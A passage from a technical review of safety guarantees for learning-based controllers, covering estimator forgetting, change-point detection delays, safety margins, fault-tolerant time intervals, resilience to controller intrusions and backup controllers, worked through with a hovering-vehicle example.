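where b is 1 for a healthy motor. While the vehicle rests in still air, the controller sets u = 0, so its readings contain information about d and none about b. Exponential forgetting still discounts the old information about b, which halves every 0.7 seconds with λ = 0.98. If the standard deviation of b was 0.05 at first, it grows tenfold in under five seconds. The band b ± 2σ then includes zero, and the filter can no longer be sure that any command would lift the vehicle.

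*A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) explains that exponential forgetting works well if the data keep carrying information about every parameter, a condition called persistent excitation. Without it, the uncertainty can grow without limit, and when a machine that has been still moves again, the estimate may react violently to noise. Engineers call this estimator windup. In a Gaussian process with a sliding window, the uncertainty rises only to its value before any data were collected.

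Nguyen's simulation shows how uninformative data can mislead an estimator. In the run with λ = 0.99 and no noise, the estimated effect of the input fell to 0.087 (true value 0.30), and the estimated effect of the current state rose to 0.917 (true value 0.65). These errors partly cancelled on the path the system was following, so it tracked its target well. But a safety filter also has to predict what a different input would do, and the errors may not cancel in that prediction.

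One remedy is directional forgetting, which discounts old information only about the parameters that new data describe. *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (2026) proves that its version keeps the stored information bounded if the model is exact and linear in its parameters and the data were informative over some finite period. Uniform forgetting needs a stronger condition on the data.

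However, directional forgetting also preserves outdated knowledge. If the resting vehicle's motor loses half its strength, the readings don't show it, because u = 0. The filter's band for b stays narrow around 1, so the filter assumes twice the climb rate that the motor can deliver. Uniform forgetting would at least have widened the band.

The controller can also keep the data informative by deliberately varying the input. *Forgetting While Remembering, an Invariant Online Data-Driven Predictive Control Formulation* (2026) adds a small random signal to every input and notes that a stronger signal improves the estimates but worsens control. For the hovering vehicle with λ = 0.98, random speed changes with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s would keep the standard deviation of b at about 0.25, but would also make the height fluctuate by about 2 cm, a fifth of the vehicle's distance from the floor.

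## How quickly can a change be detected?

Forgetting continually discards old readings, even when the dynamics haven't changed. A controller can instead keep its data until there is evidence of a change. Noise limits how fast this evidence builds up, so a single reading of −0.6 m/s from the hovering vehicle's sensor doesn't prove that the dynamics have changed. Statisticians call this problem change-point detection, and they know roughly how long the best possible test takes.

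### A running score

The standard test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review it along with its relatives. The test gives every reading y a score

ℓ(y) = ln( f₁(y) / f₀(y) )

where f₀ is the probability density of a reading in the old regime and f₁ its density in the new one. The score is positive if the reading fits the new regime better. For the hovering vehicle, whose push drops from 0 to −0.6 m/s in noise of 0.5 m/s, it works out as

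ℓ(y) = −2.4y − 0.72

Readings below −0.3 m/s score above zero. The average score is −0.72 before the drop and +0.72 after it.

The test then runs as follows:

1. Start with a total of W = 0.
2. Add the score of each new reading to W.
3. If W is now negative, set it back to 0.
4. Raise the alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Four readings of 0.3, −0.9, −0.2 and −1.1 m/s have scores of −1.44, 1.44, −0.24 and 1.92, respectively. The first score is negative, so W stays at 0. The next three bring W to 3.12.

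Without step 3, an hour of still air would lower the total to about −130,000, and after a drop the total would take another hour just to get back to zero.

### False alarms against delay

A lower threshold detects a change sooner but causes more false alarms. In an example by Xie and colleagues, the mean of a noisy signal shifts slightly at sample 500. With the threshold b = 2, the alarm comes 60 samples after the shift, while b = 1 gives a false alarm at sample 112.

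Engineers usually state the false alarm rate as a mean time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the probability of a false alarm has no clear meaning if the time of the change is unknown but not random. The delay also needs a definition, because it depends on when the change comes and on the readings just before it. Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971) defines it as the average delay for the worst time of change and the worst earlier readings. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when W is 0. Lorden also proposed simple rules that are optimal in the limit of rare false alarms.

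No test can do much better on this measure than

delay ≈ ln(A) / D

where A is the mean number of readings between false alarms and D is the average score of a reading after the change. D is the information that each reading carries about the change, and statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula is a first-order lower bound, which means that the ratio of the best achievable delay to ln(A)/D approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. As Xie and colleagues explain, CUSUM reaches the bound in this limit if b = ln(A). Moustakides later proved that CUSUM minimises Lorden's worst-case delay exactly, a result that *Quickest change detection for UAV-based sensing* (2025) recounts.

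The logarithm arises because each reading multiplies the evidence. If false alarms may occur only once in A readings, the data must favour a change by a factor of about A before the alarm is raised. Each reading after the vehicle's drop multiplies the factor reached so far by about e^0.72, roughly doubling it.

For a shift of size m in Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the information per reading is

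D = m² / (2s²)

which is 0.36/0.5 = 0.72 for the vehicle. One false alarm an hour at 50 readings a second means A = 180,000, and ln(A) is 12.1. The delay is then 12.1/0.72, or about 17 readings, which take 0.34 seconds.

| Mean time between false alarms | ln(A) | Delay after a drop of 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.0 | 0.22 s |
| 1 hour | 12.1 | 0.34 s |
| 1 day | 15.3 | 0.42 s |
| 1 year | 21.2 | 0.59 s |

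Making false alarms nearly 9,000 times rarer delays detection by only a quarter of a second, but allowing one every minute instead of one every hour speeds it up by only 0.12 seconds.

If the drop is half as large, D falls to a quarter, because D depends on the square of the shift. The delay becomes 67 readings, or 1.3 seconds. Doubling the noise has the same effect.

The figure of 0.34 seconds comes from a limit. At one false alarm an hour, a finely tuned CUSUM test needs about 15 readings instead of the 17 that the limit gives. The figure is also an average. With b = 12.1, about one drop in a hundred takes more than roughly 0.75 seconds to detect, and a safety argument has to cover those drops too.

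Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, address this second point by bounding the probability that the delay exceeds a limit. They also bound the total probability of a false alarm during a run of unknown length by letting the threshold of a CUSUM test rise with the logarithm of time. If the threshold b rises by ln(10) whenever the elapsed time grows tenfold, the vehicle's delay grows by about three readings each time.

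### When the size of the change is unknown

The scores above use f₁, so the designer has to know in advance that the push will drop to exactly −0.6 m/s. A CUSUM test built for that drop performs badly on smaller ones:

| Actual drop | Test built for this drop | Test built for a drop of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 0.08 s | 0.11 s |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.34 s | 0.34 s |
| 0.3 m/s | 1.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 0.2 m/s | 3.0 s | 21 s |

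For a drop of 0.3 m/s, the average score is exactly zero, so W reaches the threshold only through chance fluctuations. For a drop of 0.2 m/s, the average score is negative, and the alarm goes off only after a rare run of low readings.

One remedy is to try every possible size. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test scores every recent stretch of readings using the shift that fits it best. For the vehicle, a stretch of n readings with average ȳ scores 2nȳ², and the alarm comes when some stretch reaches the threshold. The evidence then grows at the full rate for any drop. Xie and colleagues note that the program usually can't update this score from one number as CUSUM does, so it must reread old readings. Practical versions reread only a limited window. With a window of 100 readings and a threshold of 12.1, the average evidence from a drop smaller than 0.25 m/s never reaches the threshold,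 however long the drop lasts.

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, take another route. Their algorithm tracks the run length r, the number of readings since the last change, and assigns a probability to every possible value of r. The user supplies a hazard rate H, the chance of a change at each step. When a reading y arrives, the program does the following:

1. For each r, it calculates how probable y was, using a prediction based only on the last r readings.
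2. It multiplies the old probability of r by this number and by 1 − H, and assigns the result to r + 1. This covers the case in which the regime continues.
3. It multiplies the same products by H instead, adds them up over all r, and assigns the sum to a run length of 0. This covers a change.
4. It rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The final prediction averages the predictions for all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. Soon after a change, short run lengths get most of the weight. Their predictions are based on little data, so the final prediction becomes uncertain again, unlike that of an ordinary Gaussian process. Adams and MacKay observed this in 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where the average signal jumps between rock layers.

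Suppose the vehicle uses this method with H = 1/180,000 and a prior standard deviation of 1 m/s for the push in a new regime. After a drop to −0.6, the probability of a change passes one half after about 20 readings, or 0.4 seconds. Not knowing the size of the drop therefore adds only about three readings to the delay. However, the method has no proven limit on false alarms or delay, and its answer depends on H. It also needs more computation as the data grow. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping unlikely run lengths from the tail of the distribution, for example those with a total probability below 1 in 10,000. A program that also applied this cut-off to short runs would delete the vehicle's new regime before evidence for it could accumulate, because each new run starts with a probability of about 1 in 180,000.

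### Triggers built on a learned model

A controller that learns online already predicts every reading, so the natural signal to test is the prediction error y − μ. But if the model keeps learning during the test, it adapts to the change and the errors shrink. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, the average total in a CUSUM test on the errors peaks at about 11.3 after the vehicle's drop, just short of the threshold of 12.1. With a factor of 0.9, it peaks at about 2.5, and the test will almost always miss the drop. The test works better when the predictions come from a model that leaves out the newest readings.

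*Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* uses the confidence bound itself as the test. Its trigger fires, and the program deletes its data, if

|y − μ(x)| > √ρ (σ(x) + s), with ρ = 2 ln( π²t² / (3δ) )

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and t is the number of readings since the last reset. The σ term allows for the model's uncertainty, and the s term allows for the noise in the new reading. If the function never changes, the probability of even one false alarm is at most δ, no matter how long the program runs.

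For that guarantee to hold indefinitely, each later reading must get a smaller share of δ, so ρ grows with t. The longer a regime has lasted, the larger a change must be to set off the trigger. For the vehicle with δ = 0.01, the error must reach 3.0 m/s after two seconds of flight and 3.9 m/s after an hour.

Neither threshold is of any use against a drop of 0.6 m/s. Two seconds after a reset, the chance that a reading after the drop exceeds the threshold is less than one in a million, and the model adapts to the new push long before that happens. The trigger is slow mainly because it judges each reading alone. Even a fixed threshold that allows one false alarm an hour would take about 28 seconds on average to catch the drop from single readings, against 0.34 seconds for CUSUM. (Xie and colleagues describe such single-reading tests as Shewhart charts, common in factory quality control.)

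Detection would be much faster with less noise. If s were 0.05 m/s, the threshold after an hour would be 0.39 m/s, and the first reading after the drop would almost certainly exceed it. A trigger that tests single readings therefore suits controller tuning, where each reading can summarise a whole trial run. For a stream of noisy sensor readings, the trigger needs to accumulate evidence over several readings. *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* mentions likelihood-based triggers as an alternative.

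### A guarantee for linear systems

The readings in the vehicle example are independent of one another apart from the change. In most machines each state depends on the one before. Xin, Chiu and Sundaram (2023), in *Online Change Points Detection for Linear Dynamical Systems with Finite Sample Guarantees*, treat this case for systems of the form

xₖ₊₁ = Aₖxₖ + Bₖuₖ + wₖ

where w is Gaussian noise and the matrices A and B are unknown and can jump. Their algorithm keeps two adjacent windows of data, each with N − 1 steps. It fits A and B separately to the older window and the newer one, and flags a change if the two fits differ by more than a threshold. It calculates the threshold from the data, a bound on the noise and a bound on the size of the matrices. After an alarm it stays silent for 2N − 2 steps, so that it does not report the same change twice.

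They prove two results:

- If nothing has changed in the last 2N steps, the probability of a false alarm at the current step is at most δ.
- If a change is large enough and at least 4N − 1 steps from any other, the algorithm flags it within N − 2 steps, with a probability that they bound from below.

The second result needs a dwell time about four times as long as the window. A longer window detects smaller changes, but it increases the guaranteed delay and requires changes to be further apart.

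Xin and colleagues simulated a drone with five state variables, sampled ten times a second. Its dynamics changed at steps 2,500 and 5,000. They ran each window length ten times:

| N | First change: average delay, misses | Second change: average delay, misses | Required spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 s, 9 of 10 | all missed | 20 s |
| 150 | 13 s, 1 of 10 | all missed | 60 s |
| 250 | 19 s, none | 22 s, 1 of 10 | 100 s |
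| 450 | 26 s, none | 32 s, none | 180 s |

The algorithm raised no false alarm before the first change in any run. The detection delays are far longer than those for the hovering vehicle because the algorithm must estimate a matrix of unknown numbers in each window and is given no regime in advance.

The theorem guarantees much weaker performance than the simulation shows. For N = 250, δ is 0.00013 per step, and an hour has 36,000 steps, so the theorem does not exclude several false alarms an hour. With the constants in the proof, the lower bound on the detection probability is above zero for this drone only if the window holds more than five million steps, or about six days of data.

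To keep the data informative about B, the second theorem also requires random inputs u. Xin and colleagues suggest treating u as a small exploratory signal added to the normal control.

### Changes that leave no trace

When the readings do not depend on the part of the dynamics that has changed, D is zero and the delay is infinite. The trigger in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* compares the model with the data only at the setting the program has just tried, so it "cannot detect changes anywhere else". Similarly, a drone that has flown slowly all day has no readings that would reveal a change in its behaviour at high speed.

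The input matters as much as the state. Suppose the hovering vehicle's motor loses half its strength, so that a command u produces a speed of 0.5u. Each reading then shifts by 0.5u, which carries 0.5u² units of information. With one false alarm an hour and a known push, the delay depends on the command as follows:

| Commanded speed | Information per reading | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never detected |
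| 0.1 m/s | 0.005 | 48 s |
| 0.2 m/s | 0.02 | 12 s |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 s |

If the vehicle is at rest, the small random speed changes described in the previous section (standard deviation 0.2 m/s) would reveal the failure in about 12 seconds.

*Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) also reports that detection time depends on the input. In a simulation with different constant inputs, some inputs exposed the fault in one step, while others took at least 42.

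Feedback can hide a change too. If a controller holds the vehicle at a fixed height and the push drops to −0.6 m/s, the controller soon raises u to 0.6 and the height recovers. A monitor that measures only the height records a brief dip. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) notes that feedback generally makes faults harder to detect because it weakens their visible effects. In its helicopter experiments, the detectors received the controller's commands as well as the sensor readings, and they found all three faults in the first test. For the vehicle, comparing the commanded speed with the measured speed reveals a steady gap of 0.6 m/s.

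A larger input u does not always make a fault easier to detect, because it can increase the model's uncertainty along with the effect of the fault. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) compares how fast the two grow. If the vehicle's designer knows the motor's strength only to within 10 percent, a detector that never raises a false alarm on a healthy motor must tolerate an error of 0.1|u|. A motor that has lost 5 percent of its nominal strength stays within this tolerance at every speed, while one that has lost half exceeds it by a margin that grows with |u|.

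### Inputs that expose faults

Active fault detection is the deliberate use of inputs to reveal faults. Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, choose the inputs for a GLR test that detects small parameter changes in a linear system over a fixed number of steps. The power of the test depends on one number, the noncentrality parameter, which is the sum of the squared effects of the fault on each prediction error, divided by the noise variance. For the vehicle with half its motor strength, this number is the sum of u² over all readings.

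The location of the fault is unknown, so the program considers a list of candidate faults and maximises the number for the one that is hardest to detect. It can fix the whole input sequence beforehand or recalculate it as measurements arrive. If there is only one candidate fault, at least one optimal input has the maximum permitted size at every step. In a simulation of a simple mechanical system, Münster and colleagues found the method more effective than passive detection.

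This makes detection within the fixed time more likely, but not certain. A stronger result is possible if the noise has a hard limit. Münster and colleagues cite earlier methods for linear systems that choose the lowest-energy input after which the measurements can fit only one of several predefined fault models.

Suppose the hovering vehicle has an altimeter that errs by at most 5 cm, and the air is known to be still. The controller commands u = 1 for 0.4 seconds. A healthy vehicle rises 40 cm, and the difference between the two altimeter readings lies between 30 and 50 cm. A vehicle with half its motor strength rises 20 cm, and the difference lies between 10 and 30 cm. These ranges meet at 30 cm, so any longer climb separates the two cases with certainty. But the controller gets information about the motor only when the vehicle climbs. If the vehicle climbs every ten seconds, a failure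 just after one climb goes undetected for nearly ten seconds.

In *Change Point Detection Approach for Online Control*, Muthirayan, Du and colleagues (2022) explain why a single test at the start is not enough. Many learning controllers first explore and then rely on what they have learned, so their estimates can be badly wrong if the system changes just as exploration ends. Muthirayan and colleagues' algorithm keeps estimating and testing for changes throughout. They prove a regret bound but no safety bound, and they assume that the system remains stable through every change.

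### When the test itself is dangerous

Informative inputs are often risky. The vehicle could also test its motor with a fast descent, which gives as much information as a climb, but from 10 cm it would hit the floor within a tenth of a second. Münster and colleagues limit the size of the input but not the state, and they predict the input's effect with the model of the healthy system, neither of which protects a machine that is already damaged.

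*Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (Mukherjee, 2022) calculates how much a safety requirement lengthens the detection delay in a simpler setting. A program repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a noisy reward, and the options' average rewards sometimes change suddenly. One option is a baseline that experts trust, and the program's total reward must always stay above a fraction 1 − a of what the baseline would have earned.

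A program that has settled on one option will not detect a change that affects only another. Mukherjee's algorithm therefore tries every option at regular intervals. With five options and an exploration rate of 0.1, each gets one forced trial every 50 rounds, so collecting 20 readings from an option this way takes 1,000 rounds. The algorithm makes these trials only while it has a positive safety budget, meaning that its estimated reward so far exceeds the required minimum. Otherwise it plays the baseline, and collects no readings from the other options, until the budget recovers.

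This waiting adds a term to Mukherjee's bound on the detection delay. The term is proportional to 1/a, so halving the permitted loss doubles it. More frequent trials shorten the delay but lose more reward when nothing is changing.

In simulations with six options and three changes, the algorithms performed about as well as others that ignored safety. However, the safety requirement was lenient. Mukherjee set a = 0.7, so the algorithms had to earn only 30 percent of the baseline's reward.

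Mukherjee notes that results for cumulative constraints do not carry over directly to constraints that apply at every step, such as staying off the floor. Under such a constraint, a controller can use only probes that are safe in every regime the data have not yet ruled out. The hovering vehicle has such a probe in still air if nothing is above it, because it can climb even with half its motor strength.

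## How does detection delay turn into an unprotected window?

A CUSUM test that is allowed one false alarm an hour takes 0.34 seconds on average to detect that the push on the hovering vehicle has dropped to −0.6 m/s. Until then, the filter keeps using the bound d ≥ −0.1. After the alarm, the controller still has to choose a new command, and the motors have to carry it out.

The detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm, and the response delay is the time from the alarm until an input that suits the new regime takes effect. Together they make up the unprotected window, during which the controller acts on a certificate that no longer holds. The vehicle survives if this window is shorter than the time to violation, which is how long it would stay above the floor if the controller never responded.

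### The time to violation

After the drop, the filter applies an input that would be safe if d were −0.1. The true push is 0.5 m/s lower. Call this shortfall e. Instead of the barrier condition, the vehicle now satisfies only

h' ≥ −αh − e

This is the old condition for a shifted quantity, h + e/α, which shrinks at a relative rate of at most α. The argument with e^(αt) therefore still works and gives

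h(t) ≥ (h₀ + e/α) e^(−αt) − e/α

where h₀ is the value of h at the moment of the change. The right side stays non-negative until

t = (1/α) ln(1 + αh₀/e)

With h₀ = 0.1 m, e = 0.5 m/s and α = 1 per second, the vehicle hits the floor after ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 seconds, about halfway through the detection delay.

As the height shrinks, the old filter raises u from 0 to 0.1 m/s, which would be the right response to a much weaker push. This delays the impact by less than 0.02 seconds compared with holding u = 0.

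### Buying time with height

To survive the window, the vehicle has to start higher. The designer can achieve this by making the filter enforce h ≥ m instead of h ≥ 0, where m is an extra margin. The filter then requires u − 0.1 ≥ −(h − m), and the vehicle rests at 0.1 + m in still air. After the drop, its height is

h(t) = m + 0.6e^(−t) − 0.5

If the height may reach zero only at the end of a window of length τ, the margin must be

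m = 0.5 − 0.6e^(−τ)

| Total delay τ | Extra margin m | Resting height in still air |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 s | 0 cm | 10 cm |
| 0.34 s | 7 cm | 17 cm |
| 0.5 s | 14 cm | 24 cm |
| 1 s | 28 cm | 38 cm |
| 2 s | 42 cm | 52 cm |
| No detection | 50 cm | 60 cm |

The last row is the filter that assumes d ≥ −0.6 from the start. Quick detection improves performance over that filter, because a controller that responds within 0.34 seconds lets the vehicle fly 43 cm lower, while one that takes two seconds lets it fly only 8 cm lower.

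The benefit of detection depends on α. With α = 5, the system already comes to rest at 12 cm under the fully robust filter, and detection within 0.34 seconds lowers that only to 10 cm. A designer should therefore check whether a larger α would be enough before adding a detector.

The 7 cm margin also depends on the air being still before the drop. If the push had been −0.1 m/s, which the old band allows, the vehicle would have rested at height m instead of 0.1 + m. The same delay would then require a margin of m = 0.5(1 − e^(−τ)), or 14 cm.

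A smaller drop can require more height than a large one. If the push falls only to −0.3 m/s, the vehicle sinks more slowly, but even a test built for this drop needs 1.3 seconds to detect it. The shortfall e is now 0.2 m/s, so the margin is 0.2 − 0.3 exp(−1.3), or about 12 cm. A test built for a drop of 0.6 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to detect the same smaller drop, which raises the margin to nearly 18 cm. A designer who wants to cover every drop up to 0.6 m/s has to plan for these intermediate drops, so the vehicle has to rest at 22 cm or more.

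The false alarm rate also affects the resting height. Allowing one false alarm a minute shortens the delay to 0.22 seconds and lowers the height from 17 to 12 cm. Allowing only one a year raises the height to 27 cm. But if the vehicle climbs at every alarm, with a false alarm every minute it will spend much of its time climbing for no reason.

### When the input sets the acceleration

If the commands set the vertical acceleration instead of the speed, the vehicle is still sinking when the right command arrives. Suppose a partial motor failure makes the resting vehicle accelerate downwards at q until the controller responds. After a delay τ, the vehicle has lost ½qτ² of height and is sinking at a speed of qτ. If the response produces an upward acceleration b, stopping the descent takes another (qτ)²/(2b) of height. Leaving out any partial correction by the old filter, the vehicle needs a total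 height of

½qτ² (1 + q/b)

With q = b = 2 m/s², a delay of 0.34 seconds requires 23 cm of height. The required height grows with the square of the delay, so twice the delay requires 92 cm, and a delay of one second requires 2 m.

Without any response, a vehicle that starts at 23 cm reaches the floor after 0.48 seconds, but it must respond within 0.34 seconds to stop in time. For such a machine, an unprotected window can therefore be too long even if it is shorter than the time to violation.

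### The fault-tolerant time interval in cars

Car makers do similar accounting under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. The guideline part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), has its own clause on the fault-tolerant time interval, with a timing model for an example control system. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) summarises the rule. The fault-tolerant time interval runs from the fault to the hazardous event that results from it, and the system must reach a safe state before it ends:

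fault detection time + fault reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

The detection time is the detection delay, and the fault-tolerant time interval corresponds to the time to violation. The reaction time, however, lasts until the system is in a safe state, not just until the right input takes effect. If "safe state" means that the vehicle with the failed motor has stopped sinking, the reaction time includes 0.34 seconds of braking. Detection and reaction then take 0.68 seconds, and the rule requires a height of 46 cm instead of 23 cm. The rule is conservative, provided that the reaction never makes things worse.

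*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the definitions to networked devices, defines the interval as the minimum time in which a fault could lead to a failure if no protective mechanism acts. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) assigns an interval to each safety goal of an automated car. Because switching off the failed system does not always put the car in a safe state, separate logic must finish switching to a fallback within that interval.

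A controller that learns online has no single interval of this kind, because the time to violation depends on the state and on how wrong the model has become. The designer therefore sets the margin m from the expected detection delay, keeping the vehicle high enough that the interval is at least as long as that delay.

The hardware also affects the delay. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* points out that latencies add up when a function is spread over many components. A central computer reduces these latencies but creates a single point of failure.

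### Commands already on their way

Better detection cannot shorten the delay before a command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) studies safety filters for systems in which this input delay is substantial. During the delay, the machine runs on commands that the controller has already sent and the filter cannot change.

Their filter therefore stores the commands that are still on their way, uses the model to predict the state in which the new command will arrive, and applies the barrier condition to that state instead of the present one. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the commands sent before the filter started keep the system safe for the first delay period.

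In one simulation, a car at 20 m/s follows another at 14 m/s, starting 105 m behind. Its commands take 1.2 seconds to act, and the gap shrinks by 7.2 m in that time at these speeds. With a filter that ignored the delay, the car violated both the distance limit and the acceleration limit. When the filter used a prediction to account for the delay, the car behaved as it would have without one, except that it received each command 1.2 seconds after the controller computed it.

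Kiss and colleagues also let the controller underestimate the delay by half. Its prediction was wrong, and the car violated the distance limit. Adding a safety term that grows near the edge of the safe set prevented the violation. If the effect of the prediction error exceeds what this term covers, their theorem guarantees only that the system stays within a larger set.

A regime change has a similar effect, because the predictor keeps using the old dynamics. If the hovering vehicle's commands take 0.1 seconds to act, the predictor places it 6 cm too high after the drop. The total delay rises to 0.44 seconds, and the vehicle has to rest at 21 cm or higher. The term for prediction errors covers the drop only if the designer included the drop's size in the error bound beforehand.

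### A timetable for faults and attacks

A controller can also fail while the machine itself stays the same, for example when an intruder takes over its software. Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, calculate how long a machine can go without a working controller. At any moment, the system in their model has one of seven statuses:

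| Status | Input to the machine | Effect on h |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Any input the attacker chooses | May fall at the worst possible rate |
| Restart, switching | Zero | May fall at the worst rate for zero input |
| Restoration | Inaccurate, while a backup restores the controller | May fall at the worst rate for these inputs |
| Normal, safety controller | A safe policy | Must rise back to the margin c, then stay above it |
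| Unsafe | Irrelevant | Already negative, with no way back in the model |

If the input directly affects the rate at which h changes, we can bound the total fall in h by multiplying the worst rate of fall in each status by the time the system spends in that status, then adding the results. This total must not exceed c, the value of h that the system maintains before an attack.

In the simplest version, the controller is out of action for a time w and needs a time r to recover. The conditions are then

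- h' ≥ −c/w for every possible input
- h' ≥ c/r under the safe policy, as long as h is below c

Successive attacks must start at least w + r apart. This minimum spacing is a dwell time, derived here from how fast the machine can recover.

If an attacker takes control of a vehicle hovering in still air and commands full descent for 0.34 seconds, the vehicle needs c = 34 cm to survive. That is twice the 17 cm at which it survives the drop in the push. The learned filter needs less height because its errors are not chosen to cause a crash. At full climb, the vehicle takes another 0.34 seconds to regain the lost height, so repeated attacks must start at least 0.68 seconds apart for 34 cm to remain enough.

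Al Maruf and colleagues also track speed when the input sets the acceleration. Their main example is a car that must stay at least 2 length units behind another and updates its input every 0.1 seconds. The car has several controllers running different software, so an intrusion makes one of them crash. This crash serves as the alarm and occurs within two control cycles of the intrusion. Restoring the controllers from a backup takes two more cycles, so the unprotected window lasts at most 0.4 seconds.

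The algorithm requires a distance of at least 2.8 before an attack and at least four cycles of normal operation after the controller is restored. In the simulation, the distance kept shrinking for a while after restoration because the car first had to slow down. The largest loss of distance was 0.11, about one-seventh of the required reserve of 0.8.

The theorem requires that, before an attack, the distance is both large enough and growing, in this example by at least 0.1 per second. The guarantee therefore covers a car that keeps falling behind the one in front, but not one that follows at a constant distance.

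Another design in the comparison restarts the controller on a schedule, with five cycles on and five off, without trying to detect attacks. This limits how long an intruder can stay in control, but the car coasts half the time. The largest loss of distance was about the same, at 0.115.

Some limits allow brief violations. In Niu, Al Maruf and colleagues (2022), in *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee*, the designer sets a budget for them. Let z be how far below zero h may fall. If the budget counts only time outside the safe set, the conditions limit that time to

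(w + r) · z / (c + z)

Niu and colleagues apply the method to a simulated Boeing 747 whose turning rate should stay within a limit for passenger comfort. After an attack that disrupted control for 0.2 seconds, the aircraft exceeded the limit for a few cycles and used less than a fifth of its budget for violations. Such a budget makes sense for comfort, but not for a vehicle that must stay above a floor.

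### Connected machines

When several machines depend on one another, attacks or faults can hit them in any order and overlap in any way. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, avoid checking every combination. They give each subsystem a criticality index, which is the worst rate at which a wrong input there can lower h compared with the normal input. If ρᵢ is the size of this rate and Tᵢ the subsystem's recovery time, the whole system is safe when

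ρ₁T₁ + ρ₂T₂ + … + ρₙTₙ ≤ c

The order and overlap of the failures don't matter because the worst-case losses add up. A subsystem with a large index needs a fast recovery, while others can use a slower and perhaps cheaper one. Each subsystem may fail only once per round of attacks, and the next round may start only after the system has had time to return to h ≥ c.

A single worst rate is often too pessimistic, so Badr and Al Maruf also divide the range from h = c down to h = 0 into slices and calculate a rate for each. Their example is a building with three heated rooms, where the average temperature must stay between 15 and 20 °C. They set c = 5, which means the average is between about 16.4 and 18.6 °C before an attack. In the simulation, which runs far faster than a real building, two rooms recover within 9 milliseconds and the third within 101. The temperature stayed within its limits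 whether the attacks came together, one after another, or with some overlap. When the recovery times were 12, 12 and 140 milliseconds, the temperature fell below 15 °C.

However, the guarantee does not seem to cover the successful runs. Badr and Al Maruf report worst-case losses of 1.80, 1.80 and 1.25, which total less than 5. These figures roughly match a calculation that counts the slices with the slowest loss first, but their theorem counts the slices with the fastest loss first. In that order, their published rates give losses of about 3.05, 2.95 and 2.30, or 8.3 in total.

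### When the delay is random

These timing frameworks assume that every delay has a known maximum. That is reasonable for restarting a computer, but a statistical test has no maximum delay, because an unlucky run of noise can always postpone the alarm. For any resting height below 60 cm, there is therefore only a probability that the hovering vehicle survives the drop:

| Resting height | Longest delay the vehicle survives | Chance that the test is fast enough |
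|---|---|---|
| 17 cm | 0.34 s | About 55% |
| 32 cm | 0.75 s | About 99% |
| 38 cm | 1 s | About 99.9% |
| 60 cm | Any | 100% |

These figures are for the CUSUM test with a threshold of 12.1, a drop to exactly −0.6 m/s and an immediate response. The 17 cm height is based on the average delay and fails in nearly half of all drops, so the margin should instead be based on a limit on long delays, such as Huang and Veeravalli's.

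The overall risk also depends on how often the dynamics change. If the push drops once in 100 hours of flight, a vehicle that rests at 32 cm hits the floor about once in 10,000 hours, and one that rests at 38 cm does so about once in 100,000 hours. Each further tenfold reduction in risk requires the vehicle to survive another 0.22 seconds of delay. The extra height needed shrinks each time because the old filter slows the descent as the vehicle sinks. The next reduction requires about 4 cm.

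## Does falling back to a backup controller keep the system safe?

A margin gives the controller time to respond to a change, and the response is often to stop using the learned model. A backup controller is a simple controller that the designer assumes to be safe in every regime considered. For the hovering vehicle, full climb serves as a backup as long as the push d stays above −1 m/s. Controllers that rely on a backup usually repeat the same cycle:

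1. Compare new readings with the model's predictions.
2. If they disagree too much, hand control to the backup.
3. Discard the data from the old regime.
4. Learn a new model, and hand control back once it is reliable enough.

When the push drops to −0.6 m/s, the backup lifts the vehicle at 0.4 m/s. The controller only needs to detect that something has changed, not what. But the backup must work under the new dynamics, and it must take over before the vehicle reaches the floor.

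### A safety value for every state

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues flew an early version of this design on real quadrotors (*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, 2017). They treat everything their model of the machine leaves out as a disturbance d(x) that depends on the state. At each state, a Gaussian process gives an interval that should contain the true value of d with 95 percent probability.

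Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis then assigns a safety value V to every state. V is the smallest distance the machine will ever have from the forbidden states if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance always takes the worst value in its interval. If V is negative, the worst disturbance can force a violation. To find V on a grid of states, the computer starts with each state's present distance from the forbidden states. It then works backwards in time, lowering a state's value wherever the disturbance can force the machine into a state with a lower value, until the values stop changing.

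For a simple case, suppose the hovering vehicle's commands set its acceleration and full thrust accelerates it upwards by at least b, whatever the disturbance does. If it is at height h and sinking at speed v, then

V = h − v²/(2b)

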